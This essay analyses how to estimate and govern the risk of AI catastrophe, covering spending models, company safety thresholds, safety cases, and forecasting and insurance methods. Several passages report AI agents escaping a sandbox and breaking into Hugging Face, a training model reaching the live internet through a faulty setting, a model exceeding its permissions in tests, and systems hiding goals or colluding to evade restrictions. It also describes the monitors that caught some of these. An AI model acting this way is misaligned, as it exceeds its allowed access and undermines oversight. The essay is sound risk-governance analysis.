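Economists can use a probability of catastrophe from AI to calculate how much society should pay to reduce that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 per person, and avoiding a 10% risk is worth $1 million.

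The $1 million figure applies the method to too large a risk. Agencies derive the value of a life from choices about small risks, such as workers accepting slightly more dangerous jobs for extra pay. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't necessarily pay $1 million, nearly 12 times annual output per person, to avoid a 1 in 10 chance.

Jones's main calculation counts only people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think governments should do the same. They argue that counting all future lives would justify extreme sacrifices that a democratic government cannot ask of the present generation, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

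### How much risk the money removes

Jones also needed to know how well the spending would work, and nobody has data on that. In his central case, the danger arrives in ten years, money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one full year's output would remove half of that half. If the risk starts at 1%, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of output spent).

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

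That result fails a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Over ten years the spending totals about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 a person, but it lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one, while it measures the value of a life relative to a single year's consumption. The last column of the table counts all ten years and keeps Jones's other central assumptions. He did not publish a result for a fixed risk of 10%, so the 40% comes from applying his formula.

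| Risk of death from AI | Value of removing all of it, per person | Yearly spending in Jones's model | Yearly spending with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | none | none |
| 1% | $100,000 | 15.8% of output | none |
| 10% | $1 million | about 40% of output | 15.8% of output |

When all ten years are counted, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile in most cases, but to support that he would need a higher risk than his central 1%, or evidence that the spending is more effective than he assumed. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

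Jones's method is more helpful for judging a single project. For 340 million Americans, a $10 billion project is worth its cost if it removes about 0.3% of a 0.1% risk, 0.03% of a 1% risk, or 0.003% of a 10% risk. Under Jones's assumptions, the first $10 billion removes about 0.012% of the risk, but a well-chosen project, such as better security against the theft of AI models, might reduce risk much more per dollar than a very large programme does on average.

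In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked what society would pay for guaranteed safety from AI if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year. Even using the low risk estimates of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, they found that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year. They concluded that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But this figure is the value of guaranteed safety, which no known spending programme can deliver.

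### Thresholds for what a model can do now

AI companies identify dangerous abilities, test new models for them, and add safeguards when a model has one or may soon have one. Flood planners on the Thames use trigger points in much the same way. AI companies mostly don't use far-future risk calculations to decide whether to train or release a model.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one reason for this preference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers can change the risk of disaster by how they train, test and restrict their models, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A company deciding what to do next needs to know how each choice would affect the risk, and it can't learn that from a single P(doom).

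Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's thresholds. OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version has two levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Company | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
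| Anthropic | A model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, protection against theft |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, records of all critical development work, outside review |
| OpenAI | High: a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Safeguards before release |
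| OpenAI | Critical: a model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |

Both companies revised their rules in 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February it dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

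The argument against pausing is sound if a pause would mainly put less careful companies in the lead. But every developer can consider itself the careful one, and if they all do, nobody pauses even when they would all prefer to. Anthropic partly addresses this with commitments that apply if it can be confident its competitors are taking the same precautions. It admits that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

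Some of Anthropic's remaining goals are easy to check. In February it set a deadline of January 2027 to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it had a result within a year of setting the goal.

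OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), when its model GPT-6 Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that threshold. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. OpenAI can justify the extra computing without estimating extinction risk, since monitoring also helps prevent ordinary break-ins.

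### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold is a level of ability that a model must not reach without safeguards, and a risk threshold is the point at which the probability of a given amount of harm is too high.

Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. If 100 people a year try to carry out such an attack, the model gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and its safeguards fail 1 time in 100, the added risk is about

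100 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year.

That is ten times the limit, so the company would have to improve its safeguards until they failed only 1 time in 1,000. With only a capability threshold, the company would know that the model was dangerous but not how good its safeguards had to be.

Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled because they address the harm directly. The thresholds also let people compare AI with other dangers, but the risk estimates are unreliable. In the example, testers can learn something about the model's ability and its safeguards, but nobody knows whether 10 people or 1,000 will attempt an attack, and that difference changes the estimate a hundredfold.

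They therefore recommend that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. That seems right, since the people who might die in an attack have no say in a company's policy but can vote for the government that appoints a regulator.

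The European Union has left most of that decision to companies. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

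For each of these, a company that signs the Code defines measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, which may mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model.

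AI companies that sign the Code also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may do so in words such as "moderate". They propose their own acceptance criteria, which European officials can question, whereas at Yucca Mountain EPA set the dose limit and the Energy Department had to meet it. Letting companies propose the criteria avoids a precise limit that nobody could defend or check, but two companies could accept very different risks and both comply.

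### When a threshold depends on a forecast

A capability threshold can still require a prediction. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better methods together normally bring a ninefold improvement each year, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year.

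METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

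METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can have a worrying ability while safeguards, or its other weaknesses, keep the risk low. METR had access to private data for the review, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version.

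On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic told potential investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on expected future models and its overall progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

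Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast, which is sensible if the safeguards take months to build. Within a year or two, outsiders can compare the forecast with the actual pace of progress.

### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed specific failures. In July 2026, some of its AI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

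In September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests.

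OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It also says the Hugging Face break-in showed that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It believes it can train its most advanced models responsibly only if they have no live internet access.

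These reasons are incidents and test results, not a long-run probability of extinction. Fear of a later catastrophe may have made OpenAI's managers take the incidents more seriously. But they could justify the pauses without agreeing whether the probability of extinction was 0.4% or 40%, because a model that breaks into another company's computers is already doing harm.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring in place. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was a fairly easy test because the engineers already knew what had happened. The September escape was a better test, and the monitoring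 flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Decisions of this kind depend on getting a warning from a failure that people can survive. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) also objects that companies plan in detail how to prevent harm but not how they would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance what they would do if, for example, a model copied itself outside its developer's control. A company that filed a plan would give up some freedom, while everyone else would share the benefit, so he suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts.

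### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers start with the main claim, divide it into smaller claims and link each to evidence. Critics then look for anything that would defeat a claim, such as a test that measured the wrong thing. OpenAI introduced safety cases as part of its response to the events of 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. It claims that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour, meaning dangerous goals that their developers neither intended nor noticed. It supports this claim with four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training the current models received, and tests of their behaviour. From each argument alone, the report concludes only that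 such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that a model is misaligned, and each argument divides the odds by four. One argument reduces the chance to 20%, and four independent ones reduce it to 0.4%. If all four depend on the same evidence, the chance stays at 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken the evidence from both earlier and current models.

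A safety case also applies only to the use it was written for. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a robot maker that wanted to use a Google DeepMind model to write software. Google DeepMind had published a case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against its users. But that case covered use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while the robot maker's limit was $10 million.

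Over 12 weeks, the team found objections it could not answer while the plan was to give the model to the whole company. It limited the model's use to product software and designed extra controls. The imaginary chief executive would now decide whether to pay for those controls and gather more evidence, rather than whether to approve the model.

### Testing a decision to halt AI

Barrett and colleagues worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, since companies work under time pressure and AI can write much of the document. They want the decision-maker to show that they understand the system, the safety argument, the decision and why they chose it over the alternatives. The decision-maker might have to defend the case without AI assistance, predict what would change if one piece of evidence proved wrong, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.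 The decision-maker would also list what they did not understand and whether the decision depended on it.

The team then sketched how this would apply to an international treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed alongside their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It divided the book's argument into four claims:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
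- The resulting systems will not have goals compatible with human survival.
- Such a system could overpower human control.
- The first lethal failure would be final, and people would not get a usable warning.

Even if all four claims are true, before signing a treaty a government also needs reason to believe that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that it must come into force now. The team found that the book's arguments for these two claims are far less developed. Much of the evidence for the claims about superintelligence itself comes from theory, analogies and experiments on much simpler systems. For instance, the team accepted that AI has become more capable as developers used more computing power and data, but questioned whether the trend would continue all the way to superintelligence.

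The team suspected that nobody could answer every serious objection to the argument. It ran out of time before writing the statement a head of government would give to show that they understood enough to decide, so it did not determine whether a decision to halt AI would be based on enough understanding. The exercise shows that the method can find missing steps in an argument for halting AI. Nobody has yet tried the proposed tests on a real decision-maker.

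Anyone who wrote a safety case for building superintelligence would face the same lack of direct evidence, so a government's failure to meet these tests would not be a reason to let development continue. Governments could end a needless halt by withdrawing from the treaty, but they could not reverse an extinction. A needless halt could still delay medical and scientific advances and leave a country behind any rivals that ignored the treaty.

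When a system has no precedent, the team recommends steps that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. This is good advice if the faults of dangerous systems appear while people can still correct them, as they did with OpenAI's agents in July. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this would happen with a superintelligence. If they are right, a government that waited for such evidence would get it too late.

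## Which limits of the older methods apply to AI risk estimates

Most estimates of catastrophe from AI look years or decades ahead, so forecasters avoid some of the worst problems in nuclear waste and climate policy. Someone forecasting 2070 doesn't need to know what people will eat in the year 300,000, or decide how much a death in 2250 should count today. But the analysts at Yucca Mountain had the advantage of studying a site whose geology had changed little in two million years, whereas AI companies replace their models within months.

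### Discounting, future societies and tiny risks

The effect of a small difference in the discount rate grows with time. Switching from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's divides the present value of damage 200 years away by about 2,800, but divides that of damage 20 years away by only a little over two. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was eight times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe within a few decades, the choice between these two groups of forecasters therefore matters more than the choice between the two discount rates.

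If the analyst also counts people who would never be born, the result depends on the discount rate as much as the price of carbon does, even if the catastrophe is only 20 years away. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue forever at its present size. Losing that future is equivalent to losing 100 years of present life at a discount rate of 1%, or 1,000 years at 0.1%. At a rate of zero, the loss is infinite.

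Not knowing what future societies will be like is also less of a problem. EPA had to make assumptions about the diet and wells of Yucca Mountain's future neighbours, but nobody needs such details to describe the harm from human extinction. Forecasters still have to predict how companies, armies and governments will behave over the next few decades, since that affects whether the catastrophe happens.

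AI estimates also don't usually depend on adding up tiny risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year for each person. In the earlier example of a nuclear plant whose releases reach everyone on Earth, each person's added risk was about a million times smaller. Scientists can't tell whether radiation doses that low kill anyone, whereas extinction would kill everyone, and the dispute is about how probable it is. The problem returns when longtermists multiply a tiny change in that probability by 10¹⁴ or more future lives.

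### No equivalent of stable geology

An estimate is useful only while the risk model behind it stays valid. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Further training or a new release can change how an AI system behaves, and it may fail in ways its developers never considered. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers have no complete blueprint of an AI model's logic, because they fit billions or trillions of numbers to data instead of designing each part. An analyst therefore can't divide the system into parts and combine their failure rates, as Rasmussen's team did with the pumps and valves in reactors.

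Even if testers knew that this year's risk of catastrophe was exactly 0.1%, the risk over ten years would depend on how the yearly risk changed.

| Yearly risk after the first year | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.2% |
| Stays the same | 1% |
| Doubles every year | 72% |

Even a perfect test of today's systems could not show which row is right. Geologists faced a milder version of this problem at Yucca Mountain, because the geological record gave them some idea of how fast faults move and how often volcanoes erupt. Nobody has found comparable bounds on how AI will change. METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up, which suggests that even the pace of change is unstable.

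Physicists once settled a question about human extinction with a reliable model. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how, in 1942, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They showed that the nuclear reactions could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. The commentary calls for the same rigor from people who warn of AI catastrophe. The request is reasonable, but the physicists had equations that applied to an explosion nobody had yet seen, and no such equations exist for a more capable AI system. If governments demand that kind of proof before they act, opponents of action will prevail without having to meet the same standard.

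Because data are lacking, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors trace a path from a feature of an AI system to a harm, then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. A spreadsheet converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate.

The bands prevent false precision, but the spreadsheet's overall score is the highest level any scenario reaches. Fifty independent scenarios with a 1 in 1,000 chance each have a 5% chance of producing at least one disaster, yet they would get the same score as one of them alone. The tool also prints a table that counts all the scenarios, so a careful reader could notice the difference, but the tool does not calculate a probability of catastrophe from all causes.

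### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to attempt a full calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one kind of attack, such as phishing by amateurs or espionage by a leading state. They followed a six-step procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which

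yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The team first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judged how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight models, the team used language models to simulate experts.

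In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. But for ransomware, which both the human specialists and the language models assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times the language models' estimate. The two groups gave similar chances of success and disagreed mainly about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the dollar amounts. A 2.2-fold difference in each of those three factors is enough to produce a more than tenfold difference in the result.

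The apparent fall in risk in the other two models is partly a statistical artifact. Suppose that without AI, 90% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 10% cost $100 million, an average of $10.9 million. A language model then estimates that AI doubles the cost of a typical attack, and gives a narrow range around $2 million. Because that range leaves out the $100 million attacks, the average falls by more than 80%, even though the estimate for a typical attack rose. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

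The method also can't estimate the risk of a completely new kind of attack. If nobody has ever tried it, the starting number of attackers is zero, so the estimate stays at zero whatever the multiplier. Rare, enormous losses are a problem too, because people struggle to allow for them when estimating an average.

### Checking estimates when people react to them

Attackers and defenders respond to each other, so any forecast of their behaviour goes out of date. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they warn that data more than a year old may no longer apply. People also respond to forecasts in climate policy and nuclear strategy, though the rock around a nuclear waste site does not. AI adds a further difficulty because the system under study may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Open Problems in AI Risk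 Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about using language models as experts, since they are the same kind of system as those whose risk they are estimating.

Risk estimates can also be hard to check when people act on them to prevent a catastrophe. If a government responds to an estimated 10% risk of catastrophe with safeguards that cut the risk to 1%, the absence of a catastrophe afterwards is almost no evidence about whether the original estimate was right.

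Even without such reactions, the record of cyberattacks is poor because criminals seldom publish their failures and companies often conceal attacks. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, expect that attacks using AI will become harder to compare with attacks that don't as AI becomes an ordinary tool. Analysts can still test parts of a cyber model against past incidents, but they have no outcomes to test a catastrophe model against, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. They can check whether the same factors remain important when different people supply the inputs, but a model can pass that check and still be wrong.

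*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes another substitute, an attempt to use a score to predict which AI systems will fail in contained simulations. In some of these, for example, a system hides a second goal, or several systems cooperate to get around restrictions. Success would be useful evidence about those simulations, but researchers would still have to show that a system behaves similarly when it has real power, which they can't safely test.

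The lack of a record weakens estimates of extinction from AI at least as much as it weakens estimates of nuclear war, for which researchers can study 81 years of crises and false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection to AI extinction estimates on this lack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes expert elicitation, the usual substitute for data, as underexplored for the most advanced AI.

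### Scenarios nobody has listed

AI analysts lack the long operating record that helps reactor analysts allow for unlisted accidents, and AI systems can do so many things that nobody knows how many scenarios are missing. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models give only a lower bound on the risk, which makes them better at showing danger than safety. If a regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, a system whose listed scenarios add up to 1 in 1,000 exceeds it regardless of what the analysts left out, but when the total is 1 in 50,000, the missing scenarios could still take the risk above the limit.

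*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI risk with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With AI, nobody has yet thought of some of the possible harms. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the work regularly. The two groups would be independent, which should make the underwriters less likely to be swayed by a vivid story.

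Their precedent is the American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the southwest. It did not ask them how likely the attack was. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover there.

Suppose the writers describe two AI disasters, and the underwriters give one a 1% yearly chance of costing $20 billion and the other a 0.1% chance of costing $500 billion. The expected loss is

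0.01 × $20 billion + 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.7 billion a year.

This method improves on an estimate based only on past AI catastrophes, which would be zero. But both probabilities are still judgements, and the total leaves out every disaster the writers failed to imagine. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove this problem.

Other researchers look for scenarios without estimating probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including biological weapons and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Instead of fault trees and event trees, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Touzet and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that examines who controls a system and how they could give it an unsafe instruction. In one example, an automated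 filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous biology procedure, and a human override comes too late. This can happen without any part breaking, so an analyst who looks only for broken parts could miss it.

Carlsmith's six premises partly avoid the need to list the routes by which power-seeking AI could defeat humanity, because they cover many of them. But premises this general are harder to test than a claim about a specific attack.

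### Estimators with a stake in the answer

In nuclear licensing, the applicant calculates the dose and a separate regulator checks it. AI companies do much of the testing of their own models and often decide which results to publish. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers report good results and leave out failures. Homeland Security Newswire points out that most people can't assess the most advanced systems and have to trust their developers.

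This bias is hard to correct for because it could push estimates up or down. A company benefits from a low estimate of a model's risk when it wants to release the model, but may benefit from a high one if it wants investors to think its technology is powerful, or wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

An insurer has a better reason to be accurate, because it loses money if its estimate is too low and loses customers if the estimate is too high. It would charge at least $200 million a year to cover a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers can bear losses only up to the low tens of billions of dollars. It describes larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as all but uninsurable. An insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between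 a loss that would bankrupt it and human extinction.

Insurers will also find it difficult to tell which AI companies are safer, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), so a careful company might not pay much less than a careless one. The article's case for charging rough premiums anyway is that they would make developers pay now for some of the damage they might cause later. Developers might then do less of the risky work, even if the premiums did not make them more careful.

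### Warning, time and recovery

Planners on the Thames could postpone decisions if they would have a warning, time to respond and the ability to recover from mistakes. AI meets these conditions for some dangers and may not for others. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive planning for public bodies because there is no agreement on how AI will develop by 2030. Adaptive planning suits a government office, which can withdraw a faulty AI tool and correct the tool's decisions.

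Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have also given useful warnings of more serious dangers. But Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that new abilities can emerge abruptly. Benchmark scores are also a less direct warning than a tide gauge, because the gauge measures the water that causes the flood, while a benchmark measures an ability that may not lead to harm.

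Companies can often respond quickly, because stopping a training run takes much less time than building a flood barrier. Governments may be slower. Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to test this without predicting which crisis will come. They describe a wide range of crises, such as an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers, and ask what a government would need to be able to do. They vary features such as whether the harm is intended, to avoid concentrating on familiar dangers. They note that 12 of 15 scenarios in an American emergency planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting plans towards terrorism.

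In their pilot, the government could rarely use the abilities it needed in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Some loss-of-control crises required 12 of the 13 abilities the team assessed, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready 28% of the time. The pilot is weak evidence about any real government because the researchers made the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list.

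The pilot gives no probabilities, but its rankings suggest where to begin. The abilities to mobilize government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis. Under that rule, the ability to limit the use of a dangerous model ranked first. The team gave every scenario equal weight, so the ranking depends on which scenarios it chose, as in the Thames examples.

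This approach could also cover dangers that official risk lists omit. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. The superforecasters' average estimate for extinction from AI, 1 in 20,000 a year, is above that minimum, but most of the risk they describe is more than two years away. Planning for a likely danger can also fail. An influenza pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

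Recovery is the hardest condition to meet. A company can repair its computers after a break-in, and insurers can pay for some larger losses, but nobody could reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which draws on climate, financial and public health regulation, recommends that policymakers be able to act early and then expand their response as conditions change.

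Waiting is a reasonable plan for dangers that first appear in a form people can survive. But nobody knows how often warnings about AI would fail. Two people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to act now if only one of them expects the warnings to work.

The table gives rough judgements of how much each limit weakens the estimates in each case.

| Limit | Nuclear waste | Reactor accidents | Nuclear war | Carbon price | AI catastrophe |
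|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model may stop being valid | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Missing scenarios | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| No record to check against | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong for extinction, moderate for cyberattacks |
| Tiny risks summed over many people | Strong for collective dose | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak, but strong if future lives count |
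| Dependence on the discount rate | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak, but strong if future lives count |
| People react to the forecast | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Estimators have a stake | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
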